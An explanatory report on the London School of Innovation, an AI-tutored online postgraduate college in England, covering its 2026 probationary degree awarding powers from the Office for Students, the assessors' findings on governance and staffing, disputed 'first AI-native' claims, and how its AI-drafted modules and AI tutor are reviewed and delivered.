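# AI-taught master's degrees at the London School of Innovation

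## What was approved in March 2026

In March 2026 the Office for Students (OfS), which regulates higher education in England, gave the London School of Innovation (LSI) permission to award its own degrees for a probationary period of four years. LSI is a small postgraduate college in Sutton, south-west London, that offers online master's degrees in technology and business. LSI's own AI tutor does most of the teaching. It explains the material, questions students and gives feedback at any hour. Human academics provide supervision and mentoring, and mark the work that counts towards the degree.

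The OfS approved the London School of Innovation as an institution, for a limited time and in four subject areas. Some of the press coverage wrongly presented this as a regulator approving AI-taught degrees.

### The permission and its terms

A college in England without the power to award degrees can still teach a degree course if a university validates it, which means the university vouches for the course's standard and awards the degree. A college with degree awarding powers (DAPs) does not need this arrangement, as IT Brief's *LSI wins degree-awarding powers for AI-led teaching* (2026) explained.

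LSI holds New DAPs, the probationary kind of degree awarding powers. According to the *Degree awarding powers assessment report for London School of Innovation* (2026) from the Office for Students (OfS), these are for providers that have delivered higher education for less than three years. The holder must carry out an agreed New DAPs plan, which sets out how and when it will meet all the criteria by the end of probation, and the OfS monitors it against that plan. A provider also needs to be registered, meaning it is on the OfS's list of recognised providers. LSI is registered, which gives its eligible students access to government loans.

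According to the Office for Students' *DAPs assessment reports* page, LSI may award taught degrees up to and including Level 7, the master's level in the English qualifications framework, in four subject areas: business and management, computing, engineering and technology, and combined and general studies. "Taught" here means that the degrees are made up of modules, unlike research degrees such as the doctorate. The term has no bearing on who or what does the teaching. The legal instrument is a two-page order, number 273 of 2026. The Stationery Office's *The Power to Award Degrees etc. (London School of Innovation Ltd) Order* (2026) gives its publication date as 13 March.

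The London School of Innovation's master's in digital innovation and entrepreneurship carries 180 credits and 1,800 hours of expected study, or ten hours per credit, according to its *Programme Specification (Flexible Online)*. A student who leaves early with 60 credits can receive a postgraduate certificate, and one with 120 can receive a postgraduate diploma. The full course takes 12 months full-time or 24 months part-time.

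New DAPs normally last three years, but LSI received four. Other recent newcomers, including the Academy of Live Technology and the Liverpool Institute for Performing Arts, have the same four-year term, according to the Office for Students' *Orders made by the OfS* page. The fourth year probably allows time for a full three years of probation and for the OfS to finish its assessment afterwards. The OfS had to extend the order of an engineering college, the New Model Institute for Technology and Engineering, to allow for both.

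LSI's order runs from 13 March 2026 to 12 March 2030. A part-time student who began in June 2028 would finish after it expired, and could receive an LSI degree only if the OfS had extended or replaced the order by then.

### How this differs from approving AI-taught degrees

The order does not grant approval for AI teaching, although Future Campus' *Masters students to be taught with AI in UK* described LSI as having its national regulator's approval "to teach degrees using AI tutors". Neither of the OfS's published summaries of the decision mentions AI teaching, and the terms of the permission would be the same if LSI employed lecturers in the ordinary way. A university that already holds its own degree-awarding powers could replace its lectures with an AI tutor without applying for a new order, but the OfS's conditions on quality would still apply.

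The OfS's order for LSI names subject areas rather than individual courses. LSI's own academic leadership, including its Academic Board, therefore approves each course, as the London School of Innovation's *FAQs* explain. The OfS can also limit an order to named degrees, as it did for the College of Legal Practice, whose order lists five awards.

The OfS did look at the AI. Its assessment team of three academics and one OfS staff member read the programme documents and watched a demonstration of the Automated Governance System, the in-house software that LSI uses for teaching, student records and committee business. The team advised that LSI was ready to operate with New DAPs and had set its courses at an appropriate level. But LSI had no students at the time, so the team could not observe whether people learned from the tutor.

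The Office for Students (OfS) says it tests whether a provider has a credible plan to meet the criteria by the end of probation. Future Campus therefore overstated the finding when it reported that the OfS had found LSI to meet "all requirements for a degree-conferring institution". LSI's director of education, Paresh Kathrani, told Times Higher Education that the decision had "validated" the school's approach (*Degree-awarding powers for new provider with AI-taught courses*, 2026). IT Brief was more careful, noting that approval leaves open whether AI-led teaching can match conventional teaching.

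The OfS covers only England. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland regulate their universities separately. Much of the coverage also gets this wrong. Future Campus called the OfS the UK's regulator, and LSI's own site refers to the "UK Office for Students".

### The school and its founders

The London School of Innovation (LSI) began in 2013 as Geeks Academy, to train more people for digital work. Its founders are Paymon Khamooshi, now its president, and Somayeh Aghnia, its chair. The school's *About LSI* page describes them as the team behind Geeks, a London software and AI consultancy, and WordUp, a language-learning platform.

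According to the Office for Students, the consultancy Geeks had run AI courses for its own staff, and their success prompted the founders to create the school as a separate entity. The two companies have contracts covering the use of resources, and the founders sit on the school's Board of Directors, but the companies have no other legal relationship. Geeks also did some of the technical work on the Automated Governance System and is due to do any further development. LSI is a non-profit company. Khamooshi (2026), in *More, not less*, writes that the founders paid for it with money from their earlier careers and ventures and took none from an investment firm.

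LSI says that it has run short professional and executive courses since 2024. Those are not degrees, and at the time of the assessment the school was delivering no higher education. It told the OfS that it would offer six courses during probation, all of them Master of Science degrees (MSc):

- MSc AI and Machine Learning
- MSc AI for Business Transformation
- MSc Data Science and Analytics
- MSc Digital Innovation and Entrepreneurship
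- MSc Digital Project Management
- MSc Software Technical Leadership

All six courses start online, although LSI has a campus in Sutton. Under the plan the OfS assessed, LSI would introduce a mix of online and face-to-face teaching towards the end of the monitoring period. Kathrani gave Times Higher Education an earlier date, the second year of operation. LSI also intends to develop twelve more master's courses during the probation, including an MSc in quantum computing and several MBAs, and to launch them once it has full powers.

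Neither group included undergraduate degrees. Yet by August 2026 the London School of Innovation was announcing accelerated undergraduate programmes for October 2027, well inside the probationary period. The order would allow them, since "up to and including Level 7" includes bachelor's degrees, but they were not among the courses on which the assessors based their advice.

### The timeline

Most of the dates below come from the Office for Students. The 2022 date for the start of the process comes from IT Brief, and the date students are due to arrive comes from Times Higher Education.

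| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The school begins as Geeks Academy |
| 2022 | The regulatory process begins |
| 2023–24 | The OfS carries out a first assessment; LSI plans to start teaching in October 2025 |
| 14 February 2025 | The OfS appoints a team to assess LSI for New DAPs |
| 21 March 2025 | LSI submits its New DAPs plan and self-assessment, and the second assessment begins |
| 9 and 11 July 2025 | The team visits the Sutton campus, then holds a second visit online |
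| 27 November 2025 | The second assessment ends |
| 13 March 2026 | LSI's degree awarding powers take effect |
| 2 April 2026 | The OfS publishes the assessment report |
| June 2026 | LSI plans to welcome its first master's students |
| 12 March 2030 | The powers expire unless the OfS extends or replaces them |

The start date had therefore already slipped once. Under the earlier plan, teaching would have been under way by October 2025, but the second assessment was still weeks from finishing. The Office for Students (OfS) explains in its notes on other orders that it cut back its work on degree awarding powers between December 2024 and August 2025 to deal with the financial troubles of existing universities. That may have slowed LSI's case, although the OfS appointed LSI's assessment team during that period.

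### Whether teaching began in June 2026

As of 6 December 2026, searches of the news and LSI's website had found no report that the June cohort started and no enrolment figure.

The available evidence doesn't show whether the first master's cohorts started as planned. On 26 August, almost three months after the planned start, LSI's site still had the line that they "begin in June 2026", with nothing on whether they had. In late October, the page for LSI's *MSc Digital Innovation and Entrepreneurship* gave 23 November as the application deadline. LSI's semesters begin around 1 February, 1 June and 1 October, so that deadline fits an intake in February 2027. It shows that the school was recruiting, but not whether the new students would be the first cohort or the third.

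In mid-November, the London School of Innovation (LSI) had anonymous student testimonials on its home page praising the quizzes, the examples and how easy the platform is to use. The testimonials do not name a course, so they could as easily come from people on the short courses that LSI has sold since 2024 as from master's students.

The lack of public reports is weak evidence that the course has not started. Future Campus had expected the first enrolments to be modest, and a college can open with a handful of online students without anyone writing about it. Anyone deciding whether to join or copy the course should ask LSI how many master's students it has and when they began. Even on the original timetable, a full-time student who enrolled in June 2026 would not complete the 12-month course until mid-2027, so there should be no graduates of the full course to ask yet.

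### The claim to be first

Future Campus makes the boldest claim, that the London School of Innovation (LSI) is the first institution in the UK, "and possibly the first in the world", to win a national regulator's approval for teaching degrees with AI tutors. IT Brief called LSI the first "AI-native university" in the UK to receive degree awarding powers. LSI's own *Which Is the World's First AI-Native University?* (2026) makes a slightly narrower claim, that the school has the strongest case for being the world's first AI-native higher education institution "that is independently scrutinised".

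LSI uses "AI-native" to mean that its founders designed the college around AI from the beginning instead of adding AI to an existing model. The OfS does not certify anyone as AI-native. LSI is not legally a university, a title that requires separate permission in England. It was far from the first new college to start with its own degree-awarding powers. The OfS gave New DAPs to the Engineering and Design Institute London in 2021 and to Multiverse, a training company, in 2022. But LSI does seem to be the first in England to both start with these powers and replace lectures with an AI tutor, as no earlier case has come to light.

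LSI's claim to be the world's first AI-native university is weaker, because the operator of Maestro University in the United States also calls Maestro "the world's first AI-native university". Masterschool's *What is Maestro* describes a personal AI tutor for every student in place of lectures. According to Wikipedia's article *Maestro University*, Maestro has described itself as an "AI university" since December 2025, three months before LSI's powers took effect, and its programmes include master's degrees. LSI excludes Maestro and other contenders on the grounds that they are AI-focused or AI-enhanced, are older institutions in transition, or lack comparable regulatory scrutiny.

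Maestro University says it is accredited by the Distance Education Accrediting Commission, which the US Department of Education recognises. But it obtained that accreditation under earlier names, as a distance-learning college for working adults, and took its present name in 2025. LSI can fairly reply that its assessors examined a college designed around AI from the start. That difference is real, but it supports a much smaller claim than "first in the world". Being early also doesn't show that a college is good. *The AI College* (2026), an investigation by the US think tank New America, found policy failures, potential legal violations and widespread frustration among students at Maestro.

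The London School of Innovation (LSI) publishes a file of guidance for language models. In it, LSI instructs them to describe the school as "an AI-native UK higher education institution" and lists the features to stress when someone asks what makes it different. A chatbot that describes LSI in those words may just be repeating the school's description of itself.

Harvard Business School offers a better-known example of AI teaching. IBTimes UK's *Harvard Built AI Clones of Its Professors* (2026) reported in August that the school was selling Foundry, an eight-week online course for entrepreneurs, for $699, and that AI avatars of its lecturers were guiding 760 company founders through it. LSI also uses avatars, which are computer-generated figures that present material or converse with students. Because the Harvard course does not lead to a degree, the school could sell it without the kind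 of permission that LSI spent about four years obtaining.

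## How a new college gets the power to award degrees

LSI applied for its own degree awarding powers instead of having a university validate its courses. It had to pass two assessments, one in 2023–24 for registration with the OfS and one in 2025 for New DAPs.

### Validation or its own powers

Validation spares a new college a lot of work. The Office for Students' *When to apply for DAPs* lists jobs that a college must be able to do before it awards its own degrees. They include recruiting external examiners (academics from other institutions who check standards and marking), approving courses, handling appeals and issuing certificates. A validating university already has the people and systems to do these jobs. Students also leave with a degree from an established institution. After three years of teaching, the college can apply for Full DAPs, which have no probationary period.

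The main reason for a college to seek its own degree-awarding powers is control. A validated college needs its partner university to agree to each course, and a university might hesitate to award a master's degree taught mostly by software. The partner can also withdraw. But a college with its own powers is responsible for its own standards, and it could lose those powers while students are halfway through a course.

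The Office for Students (OfS), the regulator, charges one fee to assess a college for registration and another to assess it for degree awarding powers. The college pays the second fee even if it fails. The whole process typically takes about three years. In April 2026, the OfS estimated in *Application and assessment* that it would start work on a new application for degree awarding powers 12 to 18 months after receiving it. It was giving priority to applications it had paused earlier and to colleges whose existing powers had a time limit.

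When the government designed the present system, the UK government's *Higher Education and Research Bill factsheet on validation* said new providers could choose to build a track record with a validating university or go "directly for probationary Degree Awarding Powers". The Office for Students now expects a college to have credible plans for teaching without its own powers until it gets a decision, for example through a validation agreement. LSI taught no degree students while it waited, but a college that wanted to copy it today would probably need a partner university even if it applied directly for its own powers.

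### Registration

A new college must register first because the OfS can give degree awarding powers only to a registered provider. LSI had to satisfy two conditions on its teaching, initial conditions B7 and B8.

B7 is about quality. The college needs credible plans for meeting three continuing conditions from the day it joins the register:

- **B1, academic experience:** courses must be up to date, challenging, coherent and effectively delivered, and must develop relevant skills.
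- **B2, resources and support:** students must have what they need to succeed, and a say in how the college runs their courses.
- **B4, assessment and awards:** marking must be valid and reliable, and the degrees must be credible.

Under B8, the college has to show that its courses match the sector-recognised standards, which describe what a qualification at each level requires. For a master's degree, these include the usual 180 credits and a description of what a student should be able to do by the end.

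Two academics and a staff member from the Office for Students (OfS) assessed LSI between December 2023 and April 2024, according to the OfS's *Assessment for quality and standards initial conditions B7 and B8* (2025). They asked for more evidence in March and visited the school on 22 and 23 April.

The course the assessors examined differed from the one LSI later put forward for New DAPs. At the time of the assessment, LSI was planning four master's degrees, which students could take either fully online or through a mix of online and on-site study. Visiting lecturers from industry would do much of the teaching, alongside "virtual mentors". Online students would have both an AI tutor and a human tutor. The assessors' favourable view of the teaching in 2024 therefore only partly applies to the AI-led model.

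### What the first assessors questioned

Much of what the assessors saw in April 2024 was unfinished. The course materials in the Automated Governance System (AGS) were incomplete and "very text heavy". LSI had no sample assignment brief or marking grid to show them, and had not decided which library resources to buy. The core modules of the MSc Software Technical Leadership included little about leadership.

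The course documents also listed no entry requirements, although LSI expected students from varied backgrounds and the courses did not cover basics such as programming and statistics. LSI replied that the technical degrees would require a first degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and that applicants to the more business-focused degrees could take a preparatory course. It also promised to add leadership to the curriculum and make the materials more visual.

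The assessors thought that the modules had too many learning outcomes for their size. A learning outcome states what a student should be able to do after the module, and assessments have to test it. When there are too many, students can have too much to prove in too little time, or markers can end up barely testing some of them. LSI's external academic advisers had made a similar criticism, and the school said it was revising the modules. It seems to have done so, at least in part. When the second team looked at the Applied Machine Learning module in 2025, it had five outcomes, which the team found appropriate.

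The assessors also questioned whether LSI's use of AI-generated course content was ethical and whether it contradicted its AI policy. That policy requires staff and students to use AI "ethically, responsibly, academically, and professionally" and to disclose when they use it. The assessors worried that students who saw LSI generate lessons with AI would assume they could generate their assignments the same way.

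LSI's co-founder answered that the director of education had years of experience in legal practice and could ensure that the content complied with the law and academic integrity standards. The school said that its website was open about how it used AI, and that the policy applied equally to lessons and students' work. It was also working with a behavioural psychologist on students' anxieties about AI.

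These answers deal with only part of the problem. A lawyer can check for copyright issues but may not spot a mistake in a lesson on deep learning. Students can't tell from a general statement on a website which parts of a module came from AI. The assessors still accepted LSI's assurances and advised the Office for Students that the school had credible plans for all three quality conditions and that its standards were appropriate.

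They also accepted several other promises on the strength of conversations during the visit. This is consistent with B7, which tests plans, so a college can pass with unfinished courses if its staff can explain convincingly how they will finish them. Registration is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the course that students eventually take.

### The New DAPs test

Once registered, a college can apply for New DAPs. The OfS first checks that the college is eligible and suitable, including its finances and management. The college also needs an up-to-date student protection plan, which covers what happens to students if it loses its powers. This plan is worth reading for anyone thinking of enrolling at a college on probation.

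The college then submits a self-assessment and its New DAPs plan, which must identify the evidence that will show it has met each criterion. Under the Office for Students' *Degree awarding powers in England* (2025), an assessment team reads both documents and the supporting evidence, asks for anything missing and then visits, usually for one or two days.

LSI answered three requests for more information, on 30 May, 16 June and 21 July 2025. During the two visits in July, the team met staff, governors and members of the Academic Board. The assessment took 36 weeks, compared with the 26 that the OfS gives as typical.

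The seven criteria fall into five groups, A to E. The table lists the subject of each criterion and the LSI documents that contained milestones missing from LSI's New DAPs plan.

| Criterion | What the college has to show | Where LSI's missing milestones were |
|---|---|---|
| A1: Academic governance | Clear responsibility for academic decisions, with students involved | Recruitment, workforce, appointments and resource plans; Governance Statement |
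| B1: Regulatory frameworks | Sound rules for awarding credit and degrees | Audit charter; workforce, appointments and resource plans; policy on transcripts and certificates |
| B2: Academic standards | Qualifications set and kept at the right level | Monitoring and Evaluation Regulations |
| B3: Quality of the academic experience | Well-designed courses, teaching and assessment | Monitoring and Evaluation Regulations |
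| C1: Staff | Enough qualified staff, with support to develop | Recruitment, workforce and staff development plans; teaching policy |
| D1: Student support | Help with academic, personal and professional development | Careers strategy; resource plan; student engagement policy; Monitoring and Evaluation Regulations |
| E1: Evaluation | Honest review of the college's own performance | None |

After the visits, the team drafts a report and the college has 14 days to comment, for instance to correct factual errors. The final version goes to the Quality Assessment Committee, most of whose members come from outside the OfS. The committee advises the OfS on quality and standards. The OfS then makes the decision, taking into account what else it knows about the college, including whether the college is meeting its conditions of registration. If the OfS is leaning towards refusing, the college gets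 at least 28 days to argue its case.

The OfS followed this sequence for LSI. Its public account of the decision mentions the committee's advice but doesn't describe it, so the assessment report is the best public source for the reasons.

### "Credible plan" and "full understanding"

The team has to decide whether the college has a credible New DAPs plan, whether it fully understands the criteria, and whether the standards of its proposed courses are at the right level. Failing on any one of these is enough for the team to advise that the college isn't ready.

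A plan is credible if the assessors can reasonably expect it to bring the college up to all the criteria by the end of probation, even if the college doesn't meet them yet. To judge "full understanding", the team assessing LSI looked at whether the school's rules fitted together and matched what other colleges do, and whether senior staff could explain how the rules would work in practice.

To pass the general test for New Degree Awarding Powers (New DAPs), a college must be an "emerging" academic community with quality systems that are effective "in prospect". For Full DAPs, it needs a "proven" commitment to standards. The older system had no such lower step. According to the UK government's *Factsheet on Degree Awarding Powers and University Title*, the Privy Council, which then granted the powers, also required a "proven commitment".

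LSI had no higher education students, so the team had no marked assignments to read and no students to interview, and it mostly judged what the school intended to do. The team told the Office for Students that it could not say definitively whether staff applied the school's policies consistently.

Some evidence came from what LSI had already done. External reviewers commented on the draft academic regulations in January 2025. The Academic Board went through their comments the next month, discussing five points at its meeting and dealing with two more by email. It also appointed the first external examiners, following its own rules. This shows that LSI could act on criticism from outsiders. But the criticism concerned documents prepared for the application, and running a course will be a harder test.

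### The verdict on LSI

The team found that LSI met all seven criteria, both for the credibility of its plan and for its understanding.

It did ask for changes to the New DAPs plan under every criterion except E1, because LSI had put commitments in other documents. For example, the dates for hiring staff were in a separate workforce plan, and the arrangements for adding students to committees were in the Governance Statement. The team wanted the main milestones from these documents included in the New DAPs plan.

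If a hiring deadline isn't in the plan that the OfS monitors, but only in another document, the school could miss it without obviously falling behind on the plan. For governance, the team recommended making the changes before probation began.

The public record doesn't make clear whether LSI did so. When the Office for Students gave New DAPs to the Academy of Live Technology, it reported that the college had made all the changes the assessors wanted and that the committee had seen the updated plan. The regulator's account of LSI's award doesn't mention the changes.

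### Who runs the school

The most substantial criticisms were about governance. LSI's formal structure clearly separates its decision-makers. The Board of Directors gives strategic authority to a Board of Governors. The governors set up the Academic Board, which is responsible for academic standards. They also appoint the president, who runs the school through an Executive Committee.

In practice, a few people held several roles. The president, Paymon Khamooshi, was also a director, the director of technology and chair of the Executive Committee. Both founders, including Khamooshi, sat on the Board of Governors, which appoints the president and holds the president to account. The team accepted that some overlap was natural in a small, new school, but said that LSI should reduce it over time so that decisions became more independent.

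The team also found that the school had "some, but limited" academic leadership. The president and the chair of governors had extensive industry experience, but neither had held a governance role in a UK higher education institution. Some other governors had academic leadership experience, including as faculty directors. This seems to be an improvement on the 2024 plan, under which the first governors were to be the president, the chair of the advisory board, the head of quality and the secretary.

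Paresh Kathrani, the director of education, had most of the academic experience among the staff. The director chairs the Academic Board and the two kinds of examination board, which confirm marks and decide degrees. The director also scrutinises the external examiners' reports and receives appeals against findings of academic misconduct. The team thought it reasonable for one post to have so many responsibilities at this stage, but it leaves LSI exposed if the director leaves or makes a poor decision that nobody else is well placed to challenge.

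LSI said recruitment would spread the roles among more people. It planned to hire programme leaders during the first year to take over some of the director of education's committee work. More staff, outside members and students would join the boards as the school grew, including up to three students on the Board of Governors. The team found this credible, but thought the plans might be "overly ambitious" because LSI needed people with specialist knowledge who were also comfortable working with AI. The team recommended checking progress in the first year.

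The answer works better for the director of education than for the founders. New programme leaders can take work from an overstretched academic, but they will be employees of a school whose founders still sit on its main boards. Independent governors would do more to address the concern about the founders. Anyone judging LSI now should ask how many governors have no other tie to the school or its founders, and whether the president still sits on the board.

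### The tie to Geeks Ltd

The school's contracts with Geeks Ltd, the founders' software consultancy, are also relevant to its independence. Geeks seconds some staff to LSI, licenses certain systems to it and supplies knowledge about the AGS. LSI told the Office for Students that these contracts provide support "without compromising LSI's independent academic governance".

The team was satisfied with the arrangement, noting that the agreements were already in place and that LSI did not intend to have any other organisation deliver its teaching. LSI also plans to use Geeks as one of several industry partners offering students career contacts and talks.

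The founders still have an obvious conflict of interest, since they have a stake on both sides of the contracts. Because so much of the school's work depends on the AGS, changing supplier would be much harder for LSI than for a college that buys a standard learning platform. The governors therefore need to be able to judge, without relying on the founders' advice, whether Geeks is doing good work at a fair price.

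### How long probation lasts

The London School of Innovation (LSI) holds new degree awarding powers (New DAPs) for four years, the usual term under the Office for Students' August 2025 guidance. The regulator's 2022 rules set the term at three years, and LSI's assessment report repeats that figure. The New DAPs plan covers the first three years, and assessors test its results in the fourth.

By then they should have students to meet, teaching to observe and results to analyse. They will apply the same criteria as for any college seeking Full DAPs. Under the Office for Students' *Regulatory framework*, there are three possible outcomes:

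- If the college meets the criteria, the OfS lifts the probationary restrictions and grants Full DAPs, again for a limited time.
- If it falls short but is likely to succeed within 12 months, the OfS can extend probation once, by up to 12 months.
- If it is unlikely to succeed even then, the OfS revokes the powers or lets them expire, and the college has to carry out its student protection plan.

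The OfS can also step in earlier if it finds serious problems during monitoring. Anyone applying for New DAPs should check the current rules, because the OfS updated both the framework and its registration guide in September 2026, according to a list of publications on the page for its *Degree awarding powers assessment report for MLA College Ltd*.

### What New DAPs do not include

A college on probation cannot validate another college's degrees or subcontract its courses. LSI therefore cannot license other colleges to deliver its AI-taught master's under its powers. It must also make sure current and prospective students know its powers are probationary.

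During probation, a college can make awards only in "the areas included" in its New DAPs plan. This could affect the undergraduate courses LSI has announced for October 2027, which were not among the six courses it put forward. "Areas" may just mean subjects, in which case LSI could argue that an undergraduate computing course falls within the plan. Even so, LSI would be sensible to agree a revised plan with the OfS before recruiting, because nobody has assessed its ability to teach undergraduates.

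New DAPs do not make LSI a university either. The Office for Students' *Regulatory framework* allows a college to apply for that title, or for the lesser one of "university college", only when its degree awarding powers have no time limit. To become a university, it must also have more than 55 per cent of its students in higher education.

The London Interdisciplinary School, another recent entrant, took about four years to move from its first powers to Full DAPs. Its first order is dated 18 December 2020, according to BAILII's *The Power to Award Degrees etc. (The London Interdisciplinary School Ltd) Order* (2020). The OfS appointed a team to assess it for Full DAPs in February 2024, and it received them from 1 January 2025. These powers are also temporary and run until the end of 2028. If LSI passes its probation and moves at the same pace, it will get Full DAPs in 2030 and could get permanent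 powers in about 2034, which would allow it to apply to call itself a university.

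## How a module is built and taught

Because LSI has its own degree-awarding powers, it can teach a module without a partner university checking it first. LSI's staff and the outsiders it appoints do the checking. They have a lot to check, because staff use AI to help write the lessons and an AI tutor then explains those lessons in different words to each student.

The best-documented module is Applied Machine Learning, which teaches students to build software that learns from data. The Office for Students described part of the module's specification in the 2025 assessment. The evidence for the later stages comes from other modules the assessors saw and from LSI's general accounts of its teaching.

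### Drafting the lessons

A module starts as a specification, which lists what students should be able to do by the end and how LSI will test it. One outcome for the Applied Machine Learning module is to "develop machine learning models using industry-standard tools". LSI classes this as a technical skill and tests it with an assignment in which students work on a complex problem, then analyse and reflect on what they did.

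LSI also gives each module one of five "teaching systems": research, professional, technical, foundational or seminar. The system affects the mix of exams and coursework and gives whoever writes the lessons a framework for interactive exercises. The assessors thought the systems were innovative and in line with good teaching practice.

Staff and AI then write the material together. According to Future Campus, they use prompt templates in a workflow with several stages. A prompt template is a reusable instruction with gaps for details such as the module's level, its outcomes and the lesson's topic. Someone fills in the gaps and the AI returns a draft. Working in stages lets staff correct an outline before the AI turns it into lessons and quizzes, where mistakes would be harder to remove.

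The assessors asked where LSI used generative AI to design its courses, and the school showed them the process in the Automated Governance System (AGS). The software includes LSI's quality requirements and automates some of the work. Neither the Office for Students nor Future Campus describes what the templates require or how much of a finished lesson the AI typically writes.

The London School of Innovation (LSI) states in *Our Approach* that AI "does not design the courses or curriculum", but the same page lists course design among the jobs that more than 150 AI agents "power". Both statements can be true if academics decide what a module covers and approve the result while AI does much of the drafting. LSI probably means this, since it adds that academics use AI throughout the process.

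### Who checks the drafts

The Office for Students lists five approvers: the module leader, the programme leader, someone from industry, an academic external examiner and the Academic Board. The assessors were satisfied that these checks would protect academic standards.

Most of the published detail is about course design. LSI's approval rules cover whether a programme matches the national level descriptors and subject benchmarks, and whether subject experts helped design it. Checking these points can reveal a module at the wrong level or a missing topic, but would not reveal a wrong formula within a chapter.

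The surviving comments are similar. An external reviewer asked whether the MSc Data Science and Analytics should cover generative AI and Spark, a tool for processing very large datasets. LSI replied that two of its modules already covered them. At a round table in January 2025, industry experts suggested adding some budget management to a module on software requirements, and LSI agreed to consider it.

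The academic reviewers of the first four programmes came from four different institutions, but the industry experts all came from one organisation with close ties to LSI. The assessors warned that this could look like a conflict of interest and might narrow the advice LSI received. LSI promised to consult more widely.

Adjuncts, who are academics on temporary or part-time contracts, seem to be mainly responsible for reading the lessons themselves. The Office for Students reports that LSI would initially hire them as contractors to help review AI-generated content and support the first online students. LSI had recruited five by the time of the assessment, and they were still in induction.

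The assessors found "some, but limited" evidence that the staff LSI had recruited knew the subjects it planned to teach. LSI acknowledged this and intended to hire more specialists. Until it does, this is a weak point in the checking of AI-generated text, which usually reads well even when it is wrong. A reviewer needs to know the subject well to notice a plausible mistake.

Several facts about the review are missing from the public record:

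- whether someone reads every lesson, or only a sample
- how much time a reviewer has for each chapter
- whether a second specialist reads the technical material
- how many errors reviewers have found, and of what kind

A college copying the model should decide these points before it generates any lessons. It should also record corrections, because a high error rate in one module is a good reason to reread the others. Some LSI modules belong to more than one degree. An error missed in AI in Business, for example, would reach students on both the AI and Machine Learning course and the Digital Innovation and Entrepreneurship course.

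### Opening the module

Students access the finished module through the AGS, on a computer or phone. Under the plan the assessors saw, each module has ten chapters, and all students get the same core content. The first session introduces the module and explains how LSI will assess it. Each activity shows an estimated time.

The assessors saw required reading, videos, quizzes and some prerecorded lectures, although LSI describes its model as a replacement for lectures.

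Before starting, students answer an automated set of questions about their background, interests and ambitions. The London School of Innovation says its software combines the answers with the prepared course content, so the tutor can choose examples and analogies to suit the student.

Students then choose whether to read the material, watch it, listen to it or work through it in conversation with the tutor. The talking AI avatar shown in press pictures is optional. Paresh Kathrani, LSI's director of education, told Times Higher Education that students could have the content in writing instead.

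### A week on the course

In April 2026, before the first master's students were due, Khamooshi described a typical week planned for a student with a full-time job. On Tuesday evening, the student would work through a new concept with the AI tutor. On Wednesday, the student would do an exercise, and the tutor would give feedback and bring back a related idea that the student had previously got wrong. On Thursday, the student would attend a live seminar with the module leader and other students. On Friday, the student would discuss a dissertation idea with a personal academic tutor.

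The lessons the assessors saw followed a loose sequence of "context, scenario, challenge, answer". In a hypothetical lesson on overfitting, where a model learns its training data so closely that it fails on new cases, the context might be why lenders use software to predict who will repay a loan. The scenario is a lender whose model predicts past defaults almost perfectly and new ones badly. The challenge is to work out what has gone wrong. The answer comes after the student has tried to explain it.

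For a student who manages a hospital, the tutor might replace the lender's loans with patients who return to hospital after treatment. LSI's president told Future Campus that this kind of tailoring took a lot of engineering, including "dynamic context injection". This usually means adding relevant details to the model's instructions just before it answers. Here, those details could include the student's job, the current chapter and a recent mistake.

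The tutor tracks progress with a knowledge graph, a map of the module in which each concept is a point and lines show which concepts depend on others. Overfitting, for instance, would depend on knowing the difference between training data and test data. London School of Innovation's *Online degrees* explains that quizzes and other exercises test each concept, and the feedback sends the student back to whatever needs more work. Staff can see the same map and a dashboard that marks students' progress red, amber or green.

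Students also work with a virtual peer. The Office for Students describes question-and-answer exercises with an avatar, set up as a discussion between two students. Explaining an idea to someone else is a good way to find out whether you understand it, and the avatar is available at any hour. But it lacks the work experience of a human classmate, who may have seen a machine learning project fail and can add something that isn't in the course materials.

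Students can also role-play situations from work, such as a tense project review or a negotiation over a technical trade-off, and repeat them to try a different approach.

The module ends with a "Socratic dialogue", in which the tutor asks questions and the student answers and reflects on the material. The assessors also saw plans for shorter weekly exercises of this kind. None of these count towards the degree.

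### Reaching the module leader

Kathrani told Times Higher Education that students can ask at any time for a one-to-one session with their module leader, who is a human academic. They may have to wait, because human tutors are available during UK office hours, at scheduled times or by email, according to the Office for Students. A student in Singapore who gets stuck on a Saturday evening will have only the AI tutor until Monday afternoon.

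Technical support is available during similar hours, from 9am to 5pm, although LSI told the assessors that it responds to critical faults at any time. LSI needs to because a system failure stops most of the teaching as well as taking down the course website.

### The other half of flipped learning

LSI calls its method flipped learning, which means that students study the material first and then use it in discussion or exercises. The AI tutor handles the first part, but LSI's accounts of the second part differ.

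The typical week Khamooshi describes includes a live seminar for debate and case work. But under the plans in the Office for Students' assessment, interactive seminars and workshops were for hybrid students, who would attend partly in person. Online students would have individual assignments with AI avatars that simulate other students. The assessors also described avatars as a replacement for live interaction on the online courses. Kathrani told Times Higher Education that "live lecturers" would arrive in the second year.

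LSI may have added live online seminars after the assessment. It promises one-to-one sessions, discussion boards and live online events on its *Our Approach* page. Applicants should ask for a particular module's seminar timetable, because a flipped course without discussion is mostly self-study with a good tutor.

Flexible start dates make seminars harder to run. Students on the London School of Innovation's flexible online route can register at any time of year and take between one and five years to finish. A seminar on chapter six works only if enough students have reached that chapter. LSI could hold the same seminar several times a year or let students join when they are ready, but it doesn't specify which in its published material.

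The online discussion forum has AI participants too. The assessors raised the possibility of misuse and accepted LSI's answer that induction, study-skills training and its misconduct policy would deal with it. Their report doesn't mention whether the forum labels AI posts. It should label them, because students need to know when they are talking to a person. The assessors wanted the OfS to compare group work for online and hybrid students once both had enrolled.

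The five adjuncts on the teaching staff also had limited experience of flipped learning. To address this, LSI gives job applicants a 60-minute test in which they turn a set of materials into a flipped session and explain how they would assess students and collect their views. The assessors thought this was a good way to recruit.

### The 81-hour module

The assessors looked at the planned workload of one unnamed 15-credit module. The Office for Students put the total at 81 hours, including the final assessment, which was an essay and an invigilated exam, each worth half the marks. The assessors judged the division of time appropriate for a master's course, where students do more independent work.

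LSI's credit regulations set ten "notional" hours per credit, a rate the assessors called common in the sector, so a 15-credit module should take about 150 hours. The example they looked at had 81 hours, or 54 per cent of that total.

The gap matters a lot to a student planning a year. A full-time student who wants to finish in 12 months has to complete 60 credits, or four modules of this size, in each four-month semester. A part-time student taking 24 months has to complete 30. The table assumes a 17-week semester and an even spread of work.

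| | At 81 hours a module | At 150 hours a module |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per credit | 5.4 | 10 |
| Full-time study, hours per week | About 19 | About 35 |
| Part-time study, hours per week | About 10 | About 18 |

The assessment never explains the difference. Its section on academic standards repeats the ten-hour rule, and its section on the academic experience notes only that each module gives estimated hours for its activities. The 81-hour figure appears later, in the section on staff.

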